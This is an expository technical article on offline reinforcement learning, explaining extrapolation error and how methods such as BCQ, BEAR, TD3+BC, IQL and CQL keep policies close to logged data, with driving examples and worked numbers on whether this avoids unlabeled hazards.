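# Behavior-regularized offline reinforcement learning as an implicit safety mechanism

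## What is offline reinforcement learning, and why does it choose untried actions?

Offline reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that learn how to act from a fixed record of past decisions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. An offline method does not act while it learns. It learns only from a log of what an earlier decision-maker did (such as a doctor, a driver, or the controller of a power plant) and the results. The goal is to find a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible. Older papers call this batch reinforcement learning.

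Most offline methods keep the new behavior close to the behavior in the log, which is called behavior regularization. Researchers adopted it because learned estimates of how good an action is can be badly wrong for actions that aren't in the log, and a method that relies on them then acts badly. But an action missing from the log may also be dangerous, such as one that no experienced driver ever took in some situation. If so, staying close to the log might keep a system away from hazards that nobody has listed for it. How far this works depends on how the errors arise and on what the log contains.

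### A driving log

Guillen-Perez (2025), in *From Imitation to Optimization*, trained driving policies on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic. The data included about 200,000 nine-second scenarios, with ten readings per second.

The *state* is the information the driving program receives at one moment. Here it consists of the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate, the positions and velocities of the 15 nearest road users, points along the nearby lanes, the intended route and the color of the traffic light. The *action* combines an acceleration between −10 and 8 m/s² with a steering angle between −0.8 and 0.8 radians. The *reward* is a single number per moment, which Guillen-Perez calculated from progress along the route minus two penalties. One is for uncomfortable maneuvers, and the other grows as the time to collision with the vehicle ahead falls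 below 2.5 seconds.

A *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The aim is a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1. Guillen-Perez used 0.95, so a reward 14 steps (1.4 seconds) ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one.

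To improve a policy one needs to know which actions lead to good returns, and that is the job of the *Q-function*. $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting according to the policy from then on. Nobody can read this number off a log directly, so a neural network (the *critic*) learns it one step at a time. Suppose the log has an entry $(s, a, r, s')$: in state $s$ the driver took action $a$, the reward was $r$, and a tenth of a second later the car was in state $s'$. Q-learning, the classic algorithm, then moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ toward the *Bellman target*

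$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The first term comes from the log, and the second is the critic's estimate of the value of the best action in the next state. When actions are continuous, like steering angles, a program can't check them all, so a second network (the *actor*) learns to output the action the critic scores highest, and the critic's score for that action replaces the maximum.

Whoever produced the log followed a *behavior policy*, $\pi_\beta$. In the driving example, this policy is a blend of many human drivers' behavior. The policy's *support* is the set of state-action pairs that it takes with nonzero probability. Exact probabilities can't be determined from a finite log, so *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an action as part of a state's support if its observed frequency there exceeds a small threshold. Actions that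 rarely or never appear in the log for a given state are *out-of-distribution*, or OOD.

One could avoid rewards and critics by training a network to copy the drivers, which is called *behavior cloning*. It has two known weaknesses. First, a clone often can't surpass the policy it copies, according to *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is a problem when the log comes from mediocre drivers. Second, small copying errors compound. A slight drift takes the car to a position that no human driver got into, where the clone has no example to copy, so it drifts further. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the known bound. If the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states from the log, its expected number of mistakes over $H$ steps can grow as $H^2\epsilon$. If an expert could also label the states that the clone's own driving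 leads to, the figure would be $H\epsilon$. For nine seconds at ten steps per second ($H = 90$) and an error rate of one in a thousand, these worst-case expressions come to 8.1 and 0.09.

The driving experiment supports this. On 1,000 unseen scenarios in a simulator, the best of three cloned policies collided in 31.1% and succeeded in 17.3%. A policy trained with Conservative Q-Learning, using the same data and network design, collided in 4.1% and succeeded in 54.4%. Conservative Q-Learning is an offline reinforcement learning method that lowers the critic's values for actions outside the log. The reward also included a penalty for near-collisions, which cloning did not use, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty and how much from lowering the values of unlogged actions.

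Explicit approaches to safety go further than a penalty inside the reward. They add a separate *cost* signal, for example 1 for every step in which the car touches something, and look for the policy with the highest reward among those whose total cost stays under a limit. This problem is called a constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP. An *implicit* safety mechanism uses no cost labels and no constraint that mentions harm, so any hazard avoidance has to come from the policy's closeness to the log. The Waymo experiment is a mixed case because it has no cost signal, but its reward includes some information about harm.

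### Safe to train and safe to deploy

People often describe offline reinforcement learning as safe, and they may mean either of two things.

One kind of safety is safety during training. A program that learns to drive by trial and error has to make mistakes to learn from them, and those mistakes are unacceptable on a public road. Levine and colleagues give autonomous driving and health care as fields where collecting data this way is dangerous, and say that letting a partially trained policy treat patients would be "out of the question". Every offline method, good or bad, removes this danger completely because it takes no actions during training.

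The other is safety after deployment, when the finished policy drives the car. Offline training alone does not assure this. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors* notes that training excludes new interaction, but the policy still meets the real environment at test time. A policy trained without harming anyone can therefore still cause a crash soon after it is deployed. Levine and colleagues say that in medicine, even a fully trained policy is a difficult prospect for clinicians.

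Only deployment safety is in doubt, but loose wording can obscure this. For instance, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that offline methods are "usually safer" than soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm, when the data are offline only, because SAC can extrapolate beyond the dataset. "Safer" here means less prone to wrong value estimates. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the textbook warns that SAC's objective doesn't guarantee that a drone will avoid collisions, and it recommends a separate safety layer. Wrong value estimates can cause collisions, but they are a different problem.

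### Extrapolation error, step by step

An offline method that only imitated the logged actions would be behavior cloning. To do better, it has to choose different actions in some situations, so it must estimate what would have happened if the driver had taken them. Levine and colleagues call these "what if" questions the core of the problem. The log provides only indirect evidence about them, because the critic has to generalize from similar entries.

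Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistake *extrapolation error*, in which the critic gives unrealistic values to state-action pairs that the data don't cover. They trace it to three related causes. First, data may be absent, in which case the estimate can be arbitrarily bad. Second, when an action's outcomes vary, the data may include too few of them to show what the action leads to. For example, if the only driver in a log who overtook on a blind bend met no oncoming traffic, the log contains no evidence that doing so is dangerous. Third, training weights each pair by how often it occurs in the log, so the critic fits the drivers' habits best and may fit poorly the actions that a new policy chooses.

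These errors matter mainly because the maximum in the Bellman target spreads them to other value estimates. In an invented example, one car follows another at a steady distance. Each step earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.95, and holding the gap returns the car to the same situation, so that action is worth $1/(1-0.95) = 20$. Every driver in the log held the gap, so the critic's values for the four other actions are guesses.

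| Action | In the log? | True value | Critic's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the gap | yes | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Ease off | no | 18 | 13 | −5 |
| Brake hard | no | 14 | 10 | −4 |
| Change lane | no | 17 | 12 | −5 |
| Accelerate | no | 10 | 24 | +14 |

Accelerating is worth only 10 because the car hits the one in front after about 14 steps and the rewards stop. The four errors average to zero, so this critic isn't optimistic overall. But taking the maximum selects 24, the one estimate that is much too high, and discards the three that are too low.

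The error now spreads to holding the gap, an action that the log does cover. Its target should be $1 + 0.95 \times 20 = 20$, but it is $1 + 0.95 \times 24 = 23.8$. Since one network produces all five estimates, raising one tends to raise its neighbors. If the estimate for accelerating stays 4 points above the estimate for holding the gap, the next targets are 27.4 and 30.8, and they level off at 96, nearly five times the true value. If it stays 20% above instead, each pass multiplies the estimate by $0.95 \times 1.2 = 1.14$, and it grows without limit. At this discount factor, any proportional overestimate above about 5% causes unlimited growth.

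Online learning would correct this mistake, because the car would accelerate, crash, and add an entry to the data, and the estimate would fall toward 10. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that such optimism can even be useful online, because it leads the learner to places it knows little about. Offline, no such entry is ever added, so the critic keeps scoring acceleration at 24 or more, and the finished policy accelerates. The obvious repair is to take the maximum over logged actions only, which keeps the target at 20. This is roughly the idea behind batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues propose in the same paper.

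Levine and colleagues explain that the unfamiliar inputs the critic receives during training are actions. The states all come from the log, but the actions come from the new policy, which is trained to choose actions that the critic scores highly. If the policy can produce an out-of-distribution (OOD) action with an excessive value, they argue, it will learn to do so. Recent papers describe nearly the same mechanism. *SMAC* (2026) traces the inflated target to the freedom to pick unseen actions for the next step, and *CoDrift* (2026) states that unconstrained value maximization drives the actor toward OOD actions.

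More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. The tutorial reproduces an experiment by Kumar and co-workers with SAC on a simulated running robot. The return first rose with training and then fell sharply. Larger datasets didn't generally prevent the drop, even though it looks like overfitting.

The fault doesn't require a neural network either. Fujimoto and colleagues construct a toy problem with two states and two actions, in which taking action 1 in the first state gives a reward of 1 and all other rewards are zero. The log contains only the two steps of the best possible behavior, which takes action 1 in the first state and then action 0 in the second to return to the first. A simple averaging method, which estimates an action's value from similar states where it was taken, learns correct values for both logged pairs. But it also assigns a high value to the untried action 1 in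 the second state, so it picks action 1 in both states, and the resulting policy is useless even though the logged behavior was optimal.

### The Hopper experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how badly this hurts DDPG, a common actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. They ran three experiments, each with five random seeds, using Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward. In each experiment, a DDPG agent learned from a log without acting, and the researchers then measured how well it hopped.

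In the *final buffer* experiment, one DDPG agent trained online for a million steps, with a lot of random noise in its actions to make the data diverse, and a fresh agent then learned from everything the first had recorded. In the *imitation* experiment, a fully trained agent acted as an expert and recorded a million steps of good hopping. In the *concurrent* experiment, the most informative of the three, two DDPG agents trained side by side for a million steps. Only one acted, with a modest amount of noise, but both learned from the same growing record.

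The offline agent did significantly worse than the acting agent in all three experiments. With the diverse log, its value estimates were highly unstable. With the expert log, where plain copying does well, it quickly began choosing actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. In the concurrent experiment, it did much worse in every trial, although both agents used the same algorithm and data. The acting agent's value estimates stayed stable while the offline agent's diverged.

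In the concurrent experiment, the acting agent learned to hop from the same log the passive agent used, so the log can't have been too small or too poor, and the algorithm can't have been unfit for the task. The passive agent lacked the chance to test its own mistakes. When the acting agent overrated a movement, it made that movement, and the log then showed the result. The passive agent overrated different movements, and the log contained little data on those.

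Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the concurrent design on 57 Atari video games and found the same general failure. Their follow-up tests also correct part of the explanation above. When they gave the passive agent the acting agent's Bellman targets in place of its own, so that both networks learned from an identical sequence of targets, the overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. So the feedback loop through the target amplifies the damage, but their evidence points to a different root cause. A flexible network trained on a fixed dataset assigns unreliable values to rarely seen actions, and a policy that picks the highest-valued action needs only an occasional overestimate to go wrong.

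A harsher version of the test supports this reading. The researchers took a well-trained agent, froze a copy of it to generate data, and let the original continue to learn passively from the copy's play. The original started nearly optimal and got rapidly worse in all but the easiest games. The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it vanished at 50%. This is strong evidence for the missing-correction account, but it is discouraging for offline learning, which by definition can't let the agent collect its own data during training.

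Whether this failure occurs depends on how much of the action space the log covers. On two small control tasks, Fujimoto and colleagues found that ordinary DDPG learned successfully from 5,000 steps of random behavior, because random actions in a small problem leave few gaps. In Atari, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) found in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that standard methods did poorly on 10 million steps from one partly trained player. Agarwal and co-workers had earlier reported good results from the 50 million steps of an agent's whole training history, which mixes the play of many successive policies. Logs from real systems tend to resemble the single player's, since hospitals and fleets of human drivers don't, and shouldn't, act at random to improve coverage.

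### Untried and harmful are different properties

Extrapolation error affects safety as well as performance because it steers the policy toward actions for which there is no evidence, and some of those will be dangerous. An overestimated action in a video game loses points, but in the driving example the policy accelerates into the car ahead because the critic assigns that action a higher value than anything the human drivers did. A method that keeps the policy inside the support prevents harm from this error, whatever the reward function and whether or not anyone has labeled a collision.

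It doesn't follow that OOD actions are the dangerous ones. Whether an action is in the log is a fact about the data. Whether it hurts someone is a fact about the road. The two can combine in any way:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Logged** | Holding a two-second gap | Tailgating, if the recorded drivers did it |
| **Unlogged** | Easing off earlier than any recorded driver did | Swerving into oncoming traffic |

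Staying close to the log permits everything in the top row and discourages everything in the bottom row. This correctly permits holding the gap and discourages driving in the oncoming lane. It also discourages the gentler driving in the bottom left, which reduces performance and sometimes safety. It does not protect against tailgating, because the drivers in the log tailgated.

The case in the top right cell occurs in practice. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) describes a simulated driving dataset in which a recorded run ends when the scene ends or when the car collides, leaves the road or leaves its route. The log includes the actions that led up to collisions, just like any others. A policy can learn to avoid those actions if the reward penalizes the crash, but it then avoids them because of the reward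 rather than because it stays close to the data.

The two cells in the bottom row look the same in the log, because easing off early and swerving into traffic both have zero entries. A method that loosens its constraint on the policy to allow one therefore also allows the other. Whether an action's absence from the log is informative depends on why it is absent. Human drivers stay out of the oncoming lane because they know what happens there, so the absence of that action from a log of their driving is evidence that it is dangerous, even if the log has no label for danger. A controller that picks actions at random leaves some out by chance, so their absence isn't evidence of harm.

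An action may also be excluded just because it is rare. Suppose a driver avoids a crash by steering onto the verge once in ten thousand times. Strictly, that maneuver is within the behavior policy's support. But if support is defined to include only actions that occur at least once in a thousand times, the maneuver falls outside it, and a policy confined to that support will never use it.

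## How do the methods keep a policy close to the data?

The methods define "close to the log" differently, so whether a driving policy may ever steer onto the verge depends on the method. Some limit the policy, either by restricting the actions it can output or by penalizing departures from the log. Others change the critic, either by never using its values for unlogged actions in training or by making those values low. The choice of method matters little for an action that makes up 70% of the log, but a lot for one that makes up 1% or never occurs.

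### Distribution, support and distance

A policy is close to the logged data in *distribution* if it takes each action about as often as the behavior policy did. It is close in *support* if it takes only actions the behavior policy took, at any frequency. It is close in *distance* if its actions, treated as points with coordinates such as steering angle and acceleration, lie near logged ones.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, argue for constraining the policy's support rather than its distribution. If the behavior policy acted almost at random, a policy close to it in distribution also acts almost at random, even when the logged data is enough to find a good policy. They would instead allow every policy that gives zero probability to actions with $\pi_\beta(a|s) < \epsilon$, so the policy can take the best remaining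 action every time.

Distance doesn't measure how often drivers took each action or show where there are gaps between the logged actions. Suppose a fallen branch blocks the middle of a road. Half of the recorded drivers steered left of it, at −0.2 radians, and half steered right, at 0.2. Steering straight ahead is only 0.2 radians from every logged action, but no driver did it, and the car would hit the branch.

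### A worked example of closeness in distribution

The standard way to keep a policy close in distribution is to charge it for its KL divergence from the behavior policy. In each state, the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\beta(\cdot|s)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the price per nat of divergence. To solve this, add a multiplier $\nu$ that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a|s)$ to zero:

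$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} + 1\right) - \nu = 0.$$

Rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\pi_\beta(a|s)\,\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)}{Z(s)},$$

where $Z(s)$ is the sum of the numerators over all actions. This formula still underlies current work. Pang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guidance MeanFlow for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from it, as do Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, although the latter write $\exp(\lambda Q)$, so a larger $\lambda$ loosens the constraint in their paper and tightens it here.

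Take an invented state with four possible actions:

| Action | Share of log | Estimated Q | Share at λ = 1 | Share at λ = 0.5 | Share at λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1 | 62.05% | 41.70% | 2.25% |
| B | 29% | 1.2 | 31.40% | 25.77% | 2.07% |
| C | 1% | 3 | 6.55% | 32.53% | 95.68% |
| D | 0% | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At $\lambda = 1$, for example, action C gets $0.01 \times e^3 = 0.201$ out of a total of 3.066, or about 6.5%.

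Action D has the highest estimate, but its probability stays at zero because zero times any number is zero. The policy therefore never takes an unlogged action, however much the critic overrates it. Action C's share rises from 1% to about 6.5%, then to about 33%, then to 96%, as $\lambda$ is repeatedly halved. This is an improvement if C really is worth 3, but the estimate for a rare action rests on few examples, and if it is wrong, the policy amplifies the error.

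The zero for D also depends on having the exact $\pi_\beta$. In practice, the program often has to estimate $\pi_\beta$ by fitting a model to the log, and a smooth model such as a bell curve gives every action some probability. If the model moves 0.1% of the probability from A to D, D's share rises to 4.6% at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it rises to 64%, which makes D the most common action even though no driver took it.

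### Restricting or penalizing the policy

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) builds the restriction into the way the policy produces an action. Fujimoto and colleagues train a generative model $G$ to produce actions like those logged in a given state. The policy then works in three steps:

1. Draw $n$ candidate actions from $G$.
2. Adjust each candidate with a second network, which can shift it by at most $\Phi$.
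3. Take the adjusted candidate with the highest Q-value.

BCQ generates the candidate actions for its Bellman target in the same way. It trains two critics and gives more weight to the lower estimate, so disagreement between them reduces the target.

The settings $n$ and $\Phi$ determine how far the policy can depart from the data. BCQ imitates the log when $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, and approaches ordinary Q-learning when candidates are unlimited and adjustments can span the whole range of actions. In the four-action example, with a perfect generative model and no adjustment, C appears among ten candidates 9.6% of the time and among a hundred candidates 63% of the time, and BCQ takes C whenever it appears. Raising $n$ therefore has much the same effect on a rare action as lowering $\lambda$. Action D appears among the candidates only if the generative model produces it by mistake or step 2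 moves a candidate onto it.

BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), the algorithm that Kumar and colleagues propose, aims at closeness in support. Because the behavior policy is unknown, they approximate the support limit with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). This compares a sample of the policy's actions $x$ with a sample of logged actions $y$, using a function $k$ that measures how similar two actions are:

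$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \text{mean } k(x,x') - 2\,\text{mean } k(x,y) + \text{mean } k(y,y').$$

The policy maximizes the lowest estimate from several critics, subject to an average MMD of at most 0.05. Training raises the weight of the MMD penalty when the MMD exceeds that threshold and lowers it otherwise.

With large samples, MMD measures closeness in distribution. But in simulations by Kumar and colleagues, small samples gave values similar to those for actions spread uniformly over the same support. A few samples show roughly where the logged actions lie but little about how often each occurs. Consistent with this, samples of four did slightly better than samples of ten, and a KL penalty in place of MMD did worse on data from a mediocre policy, even after careful tuning. However, small samples often miss rare actions. A sample of four logged actions includes C only 4% of the time, so the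 sample usually gives no sign that C is allowed.

In *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) ran BEAR with its recommended threshold and found that the penalty weight kept rising throughout training, which implies that the policy almost never satisfied the constraint. BEAR was in effect applying a heavy penalty, so calling it a constraint overstates the protection. MMD also stays finite when the policy chooses actions that are not in the data, so a high enough value estimate can outweigh any fixed penalty weight.

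Wu and colleagues made this discovery while building a general framework, behavior regularized actor-critic (BRAC), to compare such designs. In BRAC the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \alpha\, D\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi_\beta(\cdot|s)\big),$$

where $D$ may be the KL divergence, MMD or the Wasserstein distance (the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other). The penalty can also enter the Bellman target, which becomes

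$$r + \gamma\big(Q(s',a') - \alpha D(\pi(\cdot|s'), \pi_\beta(\cdot|s'))\big).$$

With this *value penalty*, an action loses value if it leads to states where the policy will later depart from the log. Without it, training penalizes the policy only for departing at the current step. This could matter for safety because a car can reach a dangerous situation through a series of steps that each look ordinary.

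The comparison covered four simulated robots with five datasets each, and every dataset held a million steps from a partly trained policy with added noise. A fixed penalty weight did slightly better than BEAR's adaptive one. According to *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the choice of divergence made no consistent difference. But Wu and colleagues measured return, so this doesn't show that the three divergences exclude the same actions. Penalizing the policy also doesn't necessarily keep the critic accurate. *BRAC+* (2021) proves that Q-values can still diverge under mild assumptions, and adds a penalty on the critic's gradient to prevent this.

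The simplest method in this family is TD3+BC, from Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They took TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in its targets, and added one term to the policy's objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2\right].$$

Here $\lambda$ multiplies the value, so a larger $\lambda$ lets the policy move further from the data. As *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) explains, TD3+BC also divides the Q-values by their average size in each batch. This keeps the balance between the two terms steady when values grow.

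Averaged over the log, the squared term equals the squared distance from the *mean* logged action plus a constant. In the branch example that mean is zero, so the penalty pulls the car straight at the branch, and only the critic can steer it away. The penalty is the same for a rare action and an unlogged one at the same distance from the mean.

Fujimoto and Gu remark that there is no fundamental argument for preferring one divergence or distance over another. That may be fair for reducing extrapolation error, but it is much less convincing for avoiding unlabeled hazards, because a squared-distance penalty permits actions that an exact KL penalty rules out.

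"A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning" reports that the performance of offline-trained policies, including TD3+BC's, varied hugely between evaluation episodes, while that of a policy trained online with TD3 did not. The paper suggests that poor generalization to states missing from the log may be the cause. If so, the whole family of methods would share this limit, because all of these penalties act on the policy at logged states. In other states, the policy's output depends on how the network generalizes.

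### How a small adjustment can leave the support

BCQ combines two kinds of closeness. Its generative model approximates the support, and its adjustment step limits distance. Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2026), in *RAMAC*, show how the adjustment can move an action outside the support. They analyze policies that draw an action $b$ from a model of the log and add a learned correction no longer than $\Phi$. The corrected action is certain to stay within the model's support only if $b$ lies more than $\Phi$ from the edge. If the logged actions form a thin band, few or no values of $b$ meet this condition. In the branch example, suppose the drivers who went left steered between −0.25 and −0.15 radians. A correction of 0.1 can turn −0.15 into −0.05, which no driver chose and may hit the branch.

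Training may not stop the policy from taking off-support actions. Fukazawa and colleagues prove that if the policy's probability density is at least $c$ throughout a reachable off-support region, the chance of an off-support action is at least $c$ times the region's volume. More training of the correction can't bring that chance to zero while that density remains. The correction follows the critic's values, and the critic is least reliable in this region.

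An artificial two-dimensional problem illustrates this. The good actions form a safe cluster in the center, surrounded by a ring of actions that give a higher reward on average but occasionally bring a large penalty. Policies that correct a sampled action placed many of their actions in the empty gap between the cluster and the ring.

The researchers then measured the share of OOD actions on three simulated robots. They counted an action as OOD if its distance to the nearest action logged in similar states exceeded three times the median. ORAAC, which corrects sampled actions, had shares of 5.6% to 29.3%. With a more flexible generative model, its shares were 18.5% to 35.4%, so a better model of the log didn't solve the problem. The researchers' own method, which applies an imitation loss to the final action, had shares of 1.0% to 1.2%. They did not test BCQ, and ORAAC's results varied widely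 between training runs, so the exact figures are weak evidence about BCQ. The geometric argument still applies to BCQ, which makes the same kind of correction as ORAAC.

An imitation loss still permits some unlogged actions. For policies with explicit probabilities, it controls the KL divergence in the reverse order, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta\|\pi)$, which becomes infinite if the new policy assigns zero probability to a logged action but rises only by a finite amount if it adds an unlogged one. Fukazawa and colleagues prove that the total probability of unlogged actions is at most $1 - \exp(-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta\|\pi))$, so a divergence of 0.1 nats allows up to 9.5%.

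### Learning only from logged actions

*Advantage-weighted regression* aims for the KL-regularized solution without a model of the behavior policy. The advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is how much better an action is than the average value $V(s)$ of its state. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2023), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derive the method by taking the solution $\pi_\beta \exp(A/\lambda)$ and fitting a network to it on the logged states. This amounts to imitation in which better actions count for more:

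$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\exp\big(A(s,a)/\lambda\big)\,\log\pi(a|s)\right].$$

In the four-action example, the average value over the log is 1.08. At $\lambda = 1$, each entry for A gets a weight of 0.92, each for B 1.13, and each for C 6.8. A flexible enough network ends up with the shares in the table, because subtracting $V(s)$ scales every weight in a state equally. Action D has no entries, so its estimate of 5 is never used. A less flexible network can still output unlogged actions. For instance, a policy that is a single bell curve would cover the gap between the two groups of drivers who avoided the branch.

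This keeps the policy close to the data, but the critic's Bellman target may still contain a maximum over unlogged actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) removes this maximum. One way to do so is to use the next logged action, which gives the target $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$. The critic then learns the value of the behavior policy without evaluating unlogged actions. But a policy improved only once using these values does very poorly on tasks that require joining good parts of different runs.

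Implicit Q-learning (IQL) therefore estimates something between the average logged action and the best one, called an *expectile*. It uses a lopsided squared error,

$$L_2^\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2,$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. Positive errors get weight $\tau$ and negative ones $1-\tau$. The critic has two parts, which train in alternation:

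$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_D\left[L_2^\tau\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)\right], \qquad L_Q = \mathbb{E}_D\left[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\right].$$

Advantage-weighted regression then produces the policy, whose choices never affect the critic.

At $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the ordinary average. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the highest value that the logged actions support (*HOFLON*, 2025). A typical setting is 0.7, according to *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026). The resulting estimates are higher than the average and conservative only compared with a maximum over all actions, although the paper describes them as more conservative than an average. In the four-action example, $V$ is 1.08 at $\tau = 0.5$, 1.13 at 0.7, 1.22 at 0.9 and 2.03 at 0.99. It approaches 3, the value of C, and never reaches 5. At the usual setting, a rare action therefore has little effect on the value that IQL passes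 back to earlier states, although the policy step can still make that action several times more common.

Learning $V$ separately also helps IQL distinguish actions that are good on average from those that turned out well by luck. A single lopsided loss on the whole target would favor both. IQL instead applies the lopsided loss only to differences between actions and uses an ordinary squared error to average over outcomes. But averaging can't correct for luck when the log has only one outcome, as with the driver who overtook on the blind bend.

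### Lowering the critic's values

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lets the critic evaluate unlogged actions but pushes their values down. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give its most common form:

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big].$$

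The first term, $\log\sum\exp$, is a smooth version of the maximum. In the four-action example it equals 5.16, just above D's estimate of 5. Minimizing it lowers the highest estimates most. The second term raises the estimates for logged actions in proportion to their frequency. The third term is the usual error between the estimate and its Bellman target $y$. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the first two terms count relative to the third.

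The penalty's push on each action's value equals $\alpha$ times the difference between the action's share of $\sum\exp Q$ and its share of the log. For D, these shares are 85% and 0%, so its value falls quickly. For A, they are 1.6% and 70%, so its value rises. For C, they are 11.5% and 1%, so CQL lowers its value too, even though C is in the log.

How far each value moves depends on how strongly the Bellman error resists. Suppose each action has its own independent estimate and the targets stay fixed at 1, 1.2 and 3 for A, B and C. Setting the derivative to zero gives

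$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{p(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right),$$

where $p$ is the action's share of $\sum\exp Q$. At $\alpha = 1$ the values settle at 1.20 for A, 0.85 for B and −1.17 for C. D has no logged target to hold it up, so its value falls without limit. (In a neural network, parameters shared between actions would restrain the fall.) Even at $\alpha = 0.1$, C ends at 0.67, below A at 1.05 and B at 1.16. A KL penalty would have made C several times more common, while CQL makes it the worst of the three logged actions. If C is the steering move onto the verge that avoids a crash, CQL may suppress it even though the log contains it.

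The formula sums over every action, which can't be done directly when actions are continuous, so practical versions estimate the sum from sampled actions. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant that weights actions by the previous policy, which they found more stable when actions have many components. They prove that CQL gives a lower bound on the policy's value under certain conditions. This bound is on expected reward, so it accounts for harm only to the extent that the reward does.

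### Penalizing uncertainty

A KL penalty depends on an action's share of the logged actions in a state, not on how many examples of it there are. An action with a 1% share has 10 examples if the state occurs 1,000 times, but only one if it occurs 100 times. A count-based penalty is larger in the second case.

The standard theoretical example is pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), which Jin, Yang and Wang published in 2021. It works backward from the last step of a task and subtracts from each estimate an amount that reflects how uncertain it is. For a small problem, where a table can hold every state and action, the update has roughly the form

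$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\hat V(s')\big] - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the log contains the pair. The policy takes the action with the highest penalized value. The square root comes from statistics. In their analysis of CQL, Kumar and colleagues use the same kind of bound, in which the sampling error of one Bellman update is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, with high probability. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many examples.

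With $c = 5$ and 1,000 visits to the four-action state, the penalized values are 0.81 for A, 0.91 for B and 1.42 for C, so the policy takes C. With 100 visits, they are 0.40, 0.27 and −2, so the policy takes A. The formula has no finite value for D because its count is zero. Kumar and colleagues use a very large penalty instead, which rules the action out in practice.

Counts help little when states are camera images or lists of positions, because almost no state occurs twice. Methods for such problems estimate uncertainty from how much several networks disagree. Prudencio and colleagues describe a version that trains several critics on the same log and subtracts a measure of their disagreement from the average Q-value.

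A model-based version applies the same idea to predictions of what happens next. It first trains several networks to predict the next state and the reward. The policy then practices inside these learned models, with the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,U(s,a),$$

where $U$ measures how uncertain the models are. It should be low for state-action pairs like those in the log and high elsewhere.

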